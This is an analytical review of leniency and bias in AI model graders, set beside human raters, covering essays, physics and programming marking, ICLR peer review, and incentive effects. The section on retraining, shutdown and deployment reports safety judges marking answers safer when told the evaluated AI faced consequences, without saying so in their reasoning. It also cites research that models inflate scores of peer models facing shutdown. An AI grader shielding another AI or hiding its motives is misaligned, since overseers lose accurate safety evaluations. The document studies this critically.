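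The executives are imperfect test cases because nobody knows which of them really belong at the bottom, and naming a prominent person in the prompt may itself raise the rating. A second study by Rilke and Sliwka avoids both problems. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, with the quality of each application drawn at random from five levels. A separate session of the same model then rated the applications without being given their intended levels. On the worded scale, applications from the lowest level mostly got a 2 or a 3, and those from the second-lowest mostly got a 3 or a 4. The model rated strong applications more accurately. A line fitted to the ratings puts an application of middle quality at about 3.7 instead of 3.

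The ratings may look more lenient than they were, since a model told to write a poor application may still write a decent one. However, the same applications got lower ratings when graded in groups of five. The average fell by 0.27 points on the worded scale and by 0.49 on the percentile scale, where each of the five scores now went to roughly a fifth of the applications. The grader could evidently tell the applications apart, but it gave few low scores until it saw better applications alongside the bad ones. Grouping also improved accuracy, whereas the percentile scale alone barely changed it.

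Grouping therefore lowered the ratings of applications and raised those of executives. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever distortion is stronger at the start, which is leniency for the applications and crowding in the middle for the executives. The tasks also differed in that the model could read the applications, while a list of five executives' names added no evidence about any of them.

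GPT-5-mini's ratings closely resembled those of managers, which cluster in the middle of the scale at some firms and near the top at others. The model produced one pattern for executives and the other for applicants. It was much less lenient in a third study, where the prompt included a worker's test result and the average for all workers.

### Checking whether an answer is correct

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a 2025 study of yes/no grading at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. People checked which feedback from six of the models was valid. As a group, the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and more than 75% of the invalid feedback, which included remarks about errors that did not exist.

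A grader that passes most invalid feedback can still look accurate when most of the feedback is valid. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a grader that passes 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback gives the right verdict 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a grader that passes everything.

A high false-pass rate can mean that the grader fails to detect errors, or that it detects possible errors and passes the work anyway. The log-odds used in the Rasch model help to separate the two. Pass rates of 96% for valid feedback and 75% for invalid feedback correspond to 3.2 and 1.1 logits. The gap of 2.1 measures how well the grader distinguishes good work from bad. A grader with the same gap but equal error rates in both directions would pass 74% of the valid feedback and 26% of the invalid. So the models had some ability to recognise invalid feedback, and much of the problem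 was that their threshold for passing work was too low. This is only a rough estimate, because it treats the pooled rates of many models as if they came from one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. The gap between its pass rates for valid and invalid feedback is 1.8 logits, slightly smaller than the group's. It caught more invalid feedback because it was stricter, not because it was better at telling the two apart.

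Using more models doesn't solve the problem either. AICET reports that taking the majority verdict of all fourteen models reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A majority vote doesn't remove a bias towards passing if nearly every model shares it.

Thakur and colleagues described a tendency towards leniency among model graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), so newer models should be checked separately. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues had models mark solutions to 18 university physics problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the solutions, which varied widely in quality. Six models marked them in March 2025 and four newer ones in January 2026, all with the official mark scheme. The researchers fitted a line relating each model's marks to a human marker's. The table uses these lines to show what some of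 the models would give to a worthless solution and to one worth half marks.

| Grader | Marked in | Human mark 0% | Human mark 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | March 2025 | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 79% | 90% |
| o3-mini-high | March 2025 | 31% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 31% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2026 | 17% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2026 | 10% | 55% |
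| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2026 | 2% | 50% |

Newer models no longer show the worst leniency, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost none on average. It even marked some flawed solutions about 30 percentage points below the human mark. But ChatGPT-5.1 was as lenient as o3-mini-high, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier.

The comparison between the two dates also has a confound. The older models marked three solutions to a problem in one prompt, while the newer ones marked each solution separately. Donaldson and colleagues made this change because they suspected the quality of the first solution was influencing the marks for the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the procedure rather than the models.

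The researchers also tested newer models on handwritten solutions. Most of them marked perfect solutions almost exactly as the human did, but they were slightly generous to flawed ones, especially those with low human marks. One student used 0.16 m in a calculation instead of the 0.15 m given in the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker gave 1 because the later results were wrong. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that other human markers might have used different criteria, so the gap may reflect the human's strictness as much as the model's leniency. On a relativity problem where a student left out one required step, every model gave the same 7 marks out of 13.

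### Essays and programming exercises

Sunkavalli found that models tended to mark essays harshly, although one might expect more leniency because essays have looser criteria than physics problems. He fixed his hypotheses and methods before collecting data, then had each model mark every essay three times. On the 977 Brazilian practice essays, the models used the exam's five official criteria, each worth up to 200 points. Eleven of the twelve models averaged below the human marks, by between 23 and 189 points out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, and only Llama 3.3 70B was lenient, averaging 30 points above the human marks.

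Nova Lite, an Amazon model, graded the essays an average of 148 points below the human marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on the human marks but fail on the model's, while only 1% would do the reverse.

The anonymous website markers behind these scores may have been generous. The English essays are a better test because two trained raters marked each one. Sunkavalli used 1,400 of them, in four sets with different tasks and scales. All eleven models gave lower average scores than the trained raters on every set. Averaged over the four sets, the gap ranged from 12% of the scale for Nova 2 Lite to 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the two human raters hardly differed from each other. For one set, Sunkavalli put the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and treated the second rater's verdict as correct. By that standard, the median model wrongly failed 66% of all the essays in the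 set, compared with 4% for the first human rater.

A model that is lenient on one set of essays may be severe on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient model on the Brazilian essays, but it marked the English ones too low by 19% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe on the Brazilian essays and in the middle of the group on the English ones. The order of the models from lenient to severe also changed considerably when Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, though it stayed nearly the same after a paraphrase of the Portuguese one. Randomness in the models' output had little effect, since minimizing it moved each model's average by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

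On the Brazilian essays, the models were also severe mainly toward good work. On average, they marked the strongest fifth 216 points below the human marks and the weakest fifth 62 points above them. Errors in the human marks exaggerate this contrast, and not every set of English essays showed this pattern. Where it occurs, a grader can be severe on average and still give weak essays higher marks than they deserve.

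Teachers were also more generous than models in a programming course for cognitive science students. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models mark 6,081 test answers collected over four years. An answer scored 1 if correct, 0.5 if almost correct and 0 if incorrect. The teachers' average was 0.73. The models' averages ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.61 for Claude Haiku 3.5, with GPT-5 at 0.41. Teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers, and GPT-5 gave them to 30%.

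This doesn't show that the teachers were right. Jukiewicz considers it possible that they gave credit for effort or overlooked mistakes when tired. Most models agreed closely with the models' majority verdict but only weakly with the teachers. That could mean that the models detected real errors, or that they were wrong in the same way about what the course required.

The prompt may have made the models grade more harshly by telling them to solve the problem first and then compare the student's solution with their own. This could expose errors that a quick reading misses, but it could also lead a model to mark down a valid solution that differed from its own. The Singapore graders judged written feedback on programs, and such feedback may be easier to accept without checking than code is. Jukiewicz reports averages and agreement but no independent check of correctness, so his models could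 have failed many good answers and still passed some bad ones.

### Scientific papers

Peer review offers far more data than any classroom. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 10, where 5 is slightly below the acceptance threshold and 6 is slightly above it. After the release of ChatGPT, some reviewers began using models to help write their reviews.

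*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024) ran a commercial detector of machine-written text on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. These reviews scored the same papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews did. The difference was larger for weak papers, at 0.45 points where another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score.

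Small differences can still decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. To measure this effect, Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar topics that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one, which was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Having an AI-assisted review was associated with a chance of acceptance 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. However, reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may have been in a hurry or less expert. Such reviewers may be more generous even without a model.

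*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) had GPT-4o write full reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, with no instruction to be lenient or harsh. GPT-4o rated nearly all of them 6 or 7, including papers that human reviewers considered poor. For papers written without detectable AI help, its ratings averaged 1.6 points higher than the human ones. Human reviewers who used a model for help were much less lenient, adding only 0.4 to 0.5 points even for the weakest papers. They may have corrected the model's rating or used the model only to write up their own opinion.

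*Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) used models of the GPT-4o family to generate 81,850 reviews of ICLR papers with three prompts. The neutral prompt produced about 27,000 of these reviews, and only 35 of them rated the paper below the acceptance threshold. The most common rating was 8, which the conference defines as a clear accept in the top half of accepted papers.

Both studies used GPT-4o or its close relatives. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, using a longer and a shorter prompt. The table groups together the ratings reported for the two conferences. The conferences changed their scales over the years, so the shares are only a rough guide.

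| Reviewer | Rated 5 or lower: longer prompt | Rated 5 or lower: shorter prompt | Rated 8 or higher: longer prompt | Rated 8 or higher: shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 50% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| OpenReviewer | 46% | 43% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% | 9% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 0% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 2% | 46% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 1% | 19% | 58% |

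The human reviewers saw neither prompt, so their figures are the same in both columns. Among the general-purpose models, only GPT-5 came close to the human figures. With the longer prompt, GPT-5 also agreed with a paper's human reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, matched the human ratings best. The other three models were lenient, and the shorter prompt made them much more so. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave 93% of papers a score of exactly 8.

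GPT-5 might have done well partly from memory, since the papers date from 2021 to 2025 and their reviews are public. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 in their own experiment because it had quite possibly seen the original reviews in training.

### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

Raw scores suggest that reviewers who use a model favour papers written with a model's help, which would give authors a reason to let models write their papers. Sharma and colleagues checked both papers and reviews for AI assistance in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. At ICLR, human-written papers scored 0.25 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews, while AI-assisted papers scored 0.63 points higher.

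Differences in paper quality explain most of this apparent favour. Human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for the others. AI-assisted reviews are lenient mainly towards weak papers, whoever wrote them, so a group with more weak papers gains more.

A grader that gave every paper 6.5 would score human-written papers 1.4 points above the human reviewers and AI-assisted papers 2.35 points above them. It would seem to favour AI-assisted papers by almost a full point, even though it gave both groups the same score. GPT-4o's generated reviews fit this pattern, with ratings 1.6 points above the human ones for human-written papers and 2.25 points above for AI-assisted papers. Among accepted papers, where quality differs less, both gaps were about 0.7.

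To control for quality, Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, using almost 11,000 ICLR papers that had at least one human and one AI-assisted review. In this comparison, the extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 to about 0.10 points, and chance could plausibly explain what remained. The researchers then used one human review per paper to sort the papers into four quality levels, and repeated the comparison with the other reviews. They found no significant difference at any level.

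A small preference may still exist. Each of the four levels contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a slight effect. Another analysis compared reviews across papers within each level and found about half a point of extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. That analysis controls less well for differences between papers, so the comparison within papers deserves more weight.

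### What could explain the pattern?

Part of the difference between tasks comes from the humans. The programming teachers gave 73% of the available marks, while ICLR reviewers' average of about 5.1 lies 46% of the way up their scale. GPT-4o gave 51% of the available marks on the programming answers, and its usual 6 or 7 for a paper lies 56% to 67% of the way up, so its level differed less between the tasks than the humans' did. This comparison is rough because the scales and the work differ. But teachers of beginners want to encourage them, and ICLR accepted only about a third of the papers submitted in 2025. A model that doesn't adjust for these norms will seem strict next to the teachers and lenient next to the reviewers, as GPT-4o did.

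Rilke and Sliwka suggest, but did not test, that models learned their leniency from human text, since public writing about leaders and employees tends to be positive. OpenReviewer's results support the general idea that a model adopts the rating scale of the text it learns from, because training on real reviews brought its ratings close to those of human reviewers. But a model that simply copied human graders would grade programming students generously and papers harshly, and the general-purpose models mostly did the reverse. Polite habits learned from text as a whole could explain the generous paper reviews, but not the low essay marks.

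The first of the seven predictions was that vague standards would keep marks crowded near the top until the grader had specific criteria. GPT-5-mini's ratings fit this fairly well, since it became less lenient once it had test results to go by. The essay marks do not fit, because the models marked severely even though good prose is hard to define with or without a rubric. More precise instructions also did not always help. Defining the scores as fifths raised the executives' ratings, and the physics graders' mark scheme had mixed effects. When Donaldson and colleagues took it away from the six older models, GPT-4o and o3-mini-high became more lenient, but o1 became less so. Four of the six models tracked the human marks more closely without it.

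Those physics graders also had no reliable way to check what they could not work out themselves, and a grader in that position may pass a wrong answer because it looks plausible. GPT-4o gave one set of solutions to an electromagnetism problem 89 percentage points more than the human marker did, and almost all the models of its time got part of that problem wrong. Among the newer models that marked handwritten solutions, those that solved more of the written problems also made smaller marking errors, though only a handful of models were compared.

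But a failure to notice faults cannot fully explain the leniency. On papers from 2025, Gemma and Qwen listed about seven weaknesses per review, compared with 5.6 in human reviews. According to Żurawicki and colleagues, they also mentioned most of the weaknesses human reviewers found. They still tended to give higher ratings, which means they took fewer points off for the problems they noticed.

The Singapore researchers call the leniency they found an agreeableness bias, which could come from tuning models on people's approval. But GPT-4o was not lenient in every role, as it should have been if such a bias applied to everything a model judges. It approved of nearly everything as a reviewer, but Sharma and colleagues also gave it the existing reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it for a final decision on each. It recommended accepting 19% of them, whereas the conference had accepted 47%,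 so it would have rejected most of the papers that the conference took.

A narrower kind of agreeableness fits better, in which the model goes along with whatever text it is given. Such a model would rate a paper highly when it sees the paper's own case, and lower when it sees a stack of critical reviews. The Singapore graders likewise tended to accept feedback that confidently described an error. *Gen-Review* also supports this explanation. Its two other prompts differed from the neutral one only in asking twice for a "positive" or a "negative" review. Changing "positive" to "negative" reversed the verdicts on the same papers, with every rating falling below the acceptance threshold and most at 4.

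Even this version does not explain why models mark essays severely, since essay writers also argue for their own conclusions. None of these studies compares the same model before and after its developers tuned it on people's approval, which would be the most direct test of whether that training makes graders lenient.

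## Does a grader become more generous when the grade has consequences?

Human raters become more generous when their verdict affects someone's pay, promotion or graduation. There is much less evidence on model graders, and the two main experiments had conflicting results. In one, a bonus that led people to add almost ten points out of 100 had no effect on GPT-5-mini's scores. In the other, three models were slightly more likely to call a response safe when told that scores would decide what happened to the AI system being evaluated.

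### Appraisals that decide pay

Some of the ratings managers give their staff decide pay rises and promotions, while others only inform research or training. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, in which researchers varied the purpose of the ratings. Ratings that affected pay or careers were 0.25 standard deviations higher on average, or 0.32 after a correction for noise in the ratings. An increase of 0.32 would move an employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

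Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. Weighting by sample size would raise the uncorrected average effect from 0.25 to 0.40 without changing its direction. Results varied across studies far more than chance would explain, and the setting accounts for part of that variation.

| Condition with the larger effect | Increase (standard deviations) | Condition with the smaller effect | Increase (standard deviations) |
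|---|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces | 0.41 | Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Practising managers as raters | 0.50 | Students as raters | 0.22 |
| Rating subordinates | 0.40 | Rating superiors | 0.09 |
| Rater observed the person directly | 0.41 | Rater read a written description | 0.15 |

The last difference could be due to chance, since only four studies used written descriptions. Still, a model grader works under conditions much like those in which the effects were smaller. It reads a text by or about someone it has never met, and it has no working relationship to protect. A model that closely copied human raters might therefore raise its marks very little when told that they have consequences.

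### Exams near the pass mark

Unlike average ratings, exams with a pass mark can show whose marks were raised, because generous graders leave a gap just below the pass mark. Students in New York have to pass the Regents exams to graduate from high school, and for years teachers at each student's own school marked them. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. Marks ran from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65. Too few students scored just below the cut-offs, and too many scored at or just above them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

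Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the marks away from the cut-offs and used it to predict how many students should have landed near them. Comparing this prediction with the actual numbers implies that teachers raised about 6% of all marks, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The city's exams for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked them centrally and their marks showed no such pattern. Dee and colleagues also cite Diamond and Persson (2016), who found significant manipulation of test scores around the cut-offs between grades in Sweden.

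Teachers in New York did not raise more marks when their own pay depended on the results. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam pass rates. Teachers at those schools raised 41% of near misses, compared with 44% at the control schools. This suggests that they raised marks more to help their students than to help themselves.

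Pressure on schools didn't increase the practice either. Teachers raised 60% of near misses before the federal and city governments began judging schools by their exam results, and 42% afterwards. Dee and colleagues conclude that altruism was an important motive, since the teachers spared students the penalties for barely failing. Self-interest can still matter elsewhere. They cite a 2003 study by Jacob and Levitt, which found that manipulation in Chicago's elementary schools responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

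Teachers' concern for students may also depend on a connection with them. In 2011, New York banned schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and the share of near misses that teachers raised fell from more than 60% to less than 20%. The following June, 164 high schools took part in a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. The share at those schools fell from 17% to less than 1%, while at the others it fell only from 13% to 12%.

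The students still needed to pass, but their graders no longer came from their own school. Central marking may also have made scores harder to manipulate, so we can't attribute the whole drop to graders not knowing the students.

### How much should a sympathetic rater add?

Economists describe this kind of generosity as a trade-off between helping someone and being accurate. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, developed an influential model of it. In a simplified version, a supervisor forms an honest estimate of a worker's performance, m, and then chooses the rating r that maximises

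$$a\,p\,r-\frac{k}{2}(r-m)^2.$$

Here p is the pay that each rating point brings the worker, a is how much the supervisor cares about that pay, and k is how much the supervisor dislikes inaccuracy. The benefit of a higher rating grows steadily, while the penalty for inaccuracy starts at zero and grows faster and faster. The first extra point therefore costs the supervisor almost nothing. The supervisor keeps adding points until the next one would do as much harm as good, which happens when ap = k(r − m), so

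$$r=m+\frac{a\,p}{k}.$$

If ap/k is 10, a worker who deserves 40 gets 50 and one who deserves 60 gets 70. Every worker gains the same amount, so the supervisor's ranking stays correct until ratings reach the top of the scale. The best workers' ratings then can't rise any further, and the ratings become compressed.

Comparisons between supervisors are less reliable because some care more than others, and in the formula above, a supervisor with twice the concern adds twice as many points. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service firm rated subordinates of similar quality very differently. Their model allows supervisors to differ both in their taste for leniency and in how much they get out of their staff.

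A firm can reduce this inflation by lowering p, the pay attached to each rating point. If p is halved, the supervisor adds half as many points. Prendergast and Topel likewise argue that firms respond to favouritism by making pay less sensitive to performance, although this also weakens the reward for good work.

A pass mark changes the calculation because a point matters only if it gets the student over the line. Suppose passing is worth B to the student and the pass mark is c. Raising a failing mark to c gives the teacher a benefit of aB and costs (k/2)(c − m)², so the teacher does it when

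$$c-m\le\sqrt{\frac{2aB}{k}}.$$

A teacher willing to add at most 5 points would raise a 60 to 65 but leave a 59 alone. If passing became four times as valuable, the limit would rise to 10 points. This behaviour is consistent with the gap in scores just below New York's cut-offs. However, the state also required schools to re-mark maths and science papers scoring between 60 and 64, which may also have affected the gap.

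The formula also implies that a teacher would treat all near misses alike if they were equally close, but New York's teachers raised fewer than half of near misses. Differences in concern could explain this. The share raised varied from 24% at schools near the lower end to 56% at schools near the upper end. Raising scores also persisted more in departments where the same teachers stayed.

### The same bonus for people and a model

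In their third study, Rilke and Sliwka compared GPT-5-mini directly with people, using data from an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka (2024). In that experiment, online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker completed ten pages of ten images. A human rater saw the worker's score on one randomly chosen page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%) and the standard deviation (15.5 points). The rater then gave a rating from 0 to 100, meant to reflect the worker's percentage of correct answers across all ten pages.

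Some randomly chosen raters also learned that the worker would receive $1 plus two cents for every rating point. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information and had it rate all 260 workers with and without the sentence about the bonus.

One page is an unreliable guide to a worker's overall performance, partly because the pages had different time limits. A worker who got three out of ten on a page probably did better than 30% overall, so the best estimate lies between 30% and the average. The lines Rilke and Sliwka fitted to the ratings imply the following scores for such a worker.

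| Rater | No mention of a bonus | Rating sets the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.5 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.0 | 35.9 |

Across all workers, people's ratings were 9.73 points higher when the ratings determined a bonus, with a 95% margin of error of about five points. GPT-5-mini's ratings were 0.05 points lower, with a margin of only 0.15, so the experiment could have detected even a small effect on the model.

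In the formula, ap/k was 9.73 for the average person. The extra points were worth about 19 cents to each worker. If the formula is right, a bonus of one cent per point should add only about five points, but the experiment tested only one bonus rate. People added roughly the same amount for good and bad performances, as the formula predicts, although the data can't rule out moderate differences.

These human raters did not know the workers and saw only numbers about them, yet the increase was almost two thirds of a standard deviation of the workers' performance. This is much larger than the laboratory studies in Jawahar and Williams's review would suggest, possibly because the money was real, whereas laboratory ratings usually have little or no effect on anyone. If so, strangers can also be generous when they believe a particular person will benefit.

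For GPT-5-mini, ap/k was practically zero. The model may have given no weight to the worker's pay, or so much weight to accuracy that the pay made no difference. The second explanation is plausible because the prompt defined exactly what the rating should measure. Taking about half the percentage on the page and adding 20 points reproduces nearly all of the model's ratings. A grader that treats the task as a calculation has few borderline cases in which sympathy could change the rating.

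The model's lenient ratings of job applications show that it can be generous when the standard is looser. Rilke and Sliwka attached no stakes to that task, such as a bonus or a job offer, so their result does not show whether stakes would have raised the ratings further.

GPT-5-mini was also more accurate than people. Its ratings were closer to the workers' true performance by 8.9 points when nobody mentioned a bonus and by 12.6 points when the rating determined one. Most of this advantage was present even without a bonus to make people generous, so it came from using the evidence more consistently.

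### Retraining, shutdown and deployment

Gupta and colleagues tested a different kind of consequence. They used four types of responses, 1,520 in total: safe answers, borderline answers with partly harmful or misleading content, refusals, and overtly harmful answers. The graders were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

The baseline instructions described the grader only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three versions added a short passage about the purpose of the evaluation. Models with consistently low scores would be retrained in the first version and permanently shut down in the second. In the third, models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of people.

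Gupta and colleagues report that "unsafe" verdicts fell by about 3 percentage points on average across two sets of safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard. The largest drop they highlight was for DeepSeek-R1 on borderline HarmBench answers, which it rated unsafe 33.1% of the time at baseline and 23.3% when told about deployment.

The average of 3 points seems too high. In the complete results, the drop averages 1.6 points across the two benchmarks, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. Qwen's entries in the summary table supposedly cover both benchmarks, but they match its HarmBench results alone.

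The biggest changes were mostly on borderline answers, and a small, uniform drop in severity could explain this, since it would change borderline verdicts most. When Qwen read about retraining, the share of HarmBench answers it called unsafe fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for borderline answers, from 10.0% to 7.3% for safe ones and from 96.0% to 94.7% for overtly harmful ones. The three drops are similar in log-odds, at 0.26 to 0.34 logits, so they don't show that Qwen used a different standard for borderline answers.

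Gupta and colleagues call the leniency under the deployment passage a paradox, presumably because the prospect of releasing an unsafe model to millions of people should make a grader stricter. The leniency would not be paradoxical in a grader inclined to help the evaluated model, since a higher score helps that model whether it brings a reward or prevents a punishment.

The order of the effects is harder to explain by concern for the model. A grader with that concern should react more to permanent shutdown than to retraining, especially as the passage described retraining as a way to improve the model. But in the complete results for the two safety benchmarks, the average drop was 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for shutdown and 1.2 for deployment.

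### Did the stakes cause the shift?

Gupta and colleagues did not use a neutral passage as a control, and their passages included more than the stakes. All three began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and two described the evaluation as part of a safety programme or audit. Any of these features could have affected the verdicts.

DeepSeek-R1's drop, the largest, may be partly due to chance. Its setting allowed answers to vary from run to run, and the experiment had no second baseline run to measure that variation. The other two graders ran at a setting that removes most of this variation. Their largest drops on HarmBench were 6.0 points for Qwen and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so randomness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern there.

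Gupta and colleagues also argue that the direction was too consistent to be a coincidence. They divided the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, response type and passage, and counted 58 as lenient, including cells where nothing changed. In their complete results, "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 cells, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

The cells are not independent, so the 46 falls against 16 rises are less convincing than they would otherwise be. The results for all three passages use the same baseline, so an unusually high baseline makes all three look lenient. Averaging over the passages leaves 24 groups, in which the graders became more lenient fairly consistently on HarmBench but hardly at all on WildGuard. On HarmBench, "unsafe" verdicts fell in 11 of 12 groups and stayed the same in the other. On WildGuard, they fell in six,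 rose in five and stayed the same in one.

The tests of individual cells have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues report significance tests for what they describe as the five largest changes, all drops. But DeepSeek-V3 became harsher by 11.3 points in one cell, a larger change than four of the five they tested.

That increase was on refusals in MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions that is not part of the 72 cells. Refusing such a question is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, yet DeepSeek-V3 called 55% of the refusals unsafe at baseline. That share rose to 64% with the retraining passage, 66% with the shutdown passage and 59% with the deployment passage. Qwen also judged refusals more harshly in two of the three versions. On the same benchmark, both models became more lenient towards flawed answers. A tendency to protect the evaluated model would not by itself explain why they became harsher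 on its refusals.

Some of the leniency also made the verdicts more accurate. Qwen wrongly called 10% of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe at baseline, and each of the three passages reduced this to 7.3%. DeepSeek-R1's rate on the same benchmark fell from 9.4% to between 5.5% and 8.1%. The drop in "unsafe" verdicts matters more for harmful answers, where every additional "safe" verdict is a mistake.

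### What the reasoning did not mention

If the stakes influence a grader, its written reasoning might show this. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's judgments for words related to retraining, shutdown, deployment or consequences and found none. They conclude that the model hid or failed to notice its own bias, so people who check its reasoning would miss the bias.

The complete absence of these words is surprising because the list included common terms such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Some should turn up by chance when a model reasons about thousands of responses, many of them to harmful requests. A count of zero could mean that the search failed or that much of the reasoning was missing. The complete results also list only 9 to 13 DeepSeek-R1 judgments out of 80 in each MT-Bench group they include, although Gupta and colleagues report getting a usable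 verdict every time.

Even a reliable count of zero mentions of the stakes would not prove that the model was hiding a motive. If the longer instructions changed the verdicts for some other reason, there would be no concern about the stakes to report. Likewise, if an author's name affected a mark and the grader didn't mention it, the omission would not prove that the grader was hiding the influence.

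### Why might the two experiments disagree?

The clearest difference is in the evidence the graders had. GPT-5-mini had a number, a known average and an exact definition of the rating. The safety graders had to label texts "safe" or "unsafe" without a definition of either word, and many of the texts were deliberately ambiguous. Both results make sense if stakes affect only judgments that the evidence doesn't settle. That would also fit the prediction that pass/fail decisions change most near the pass mark.

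The experiments also differed in who the grade affected, since in one a person could gain up to two dollars and in the other an AI system faced retraining, removal or wider use. Other research from 2026 found that models inflate the scores of peer models facing shutdown, so some may grade leniently to help another AI system survive. The stakes-framing experiment offers little support for that explanation, because shutdown had no more effect than retraining.

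Newer models may also be better at ignoring irrelevant information. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024, and GPT-5-mini in 2025. Gupta and colleagues tested no proprietary frontier models. The two experiments also used models from different companies, with different tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of model age.

A more decisive experiment would give the same graders both a calculation and a loosely defined task, and would vary whether low marks hurt or help the student. In one version of the prompt, students with low marks would lose a scholarship; in another, they would receive free tutoring. If a grader adjusts marks to help the student, it should be more generous in the first version. If marks rise equally in both, the grader is probably not reacting to what will happen to the student.

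## Does knowing who wrote the work change the grade?

Both people and models grade the same work differently when they know who wrote it. In most of the experiments on peer review, an author's status mattered more than their gender or ethnicity.

Knowing the author's name can change grades in two ways. Suppose a grader gives two anonymous essays a 6 each. If both marks rise to 7 once the names appear, the grader is lenient towards named authors in general. If one rises to 7 and the other falls to 5, the grader favours one author over the other, and the average is still 6. Researchers need the anonymous marks to distinguish these effects, and many studies lack them.

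### Peer reviewers who see the author's name

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a computer science conference. They split the reviewers at random into two halves and showed the authors' names and affiliations to only one half. Most of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each half.

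Reviewers who saw the authors' names and reviewers who didn't were about equally generous. On a scale from −6 to 6, the average score was −2.07 with names and −1.90 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the names seem to have changed which papers did well. The odds of a positive review were 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, 1.63 times as high for a famous author, and 1.58 times as high for an author at one of the top 50 universities. In the fitted model, an average paper with none of these advantages had a 14% chance of a positive review, and having an author at one of the four companies would raise that to 25%.

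These multipliers may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues controlled for quality by using the double-blind reviewers' scores, but two double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If the four companies do submit better papers, a noisy measure of quality captures only part of their advantage, and the rest looks like favouritism. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names preferred papers from top universities and companies, so they may have ended up with papers they already expected to like.

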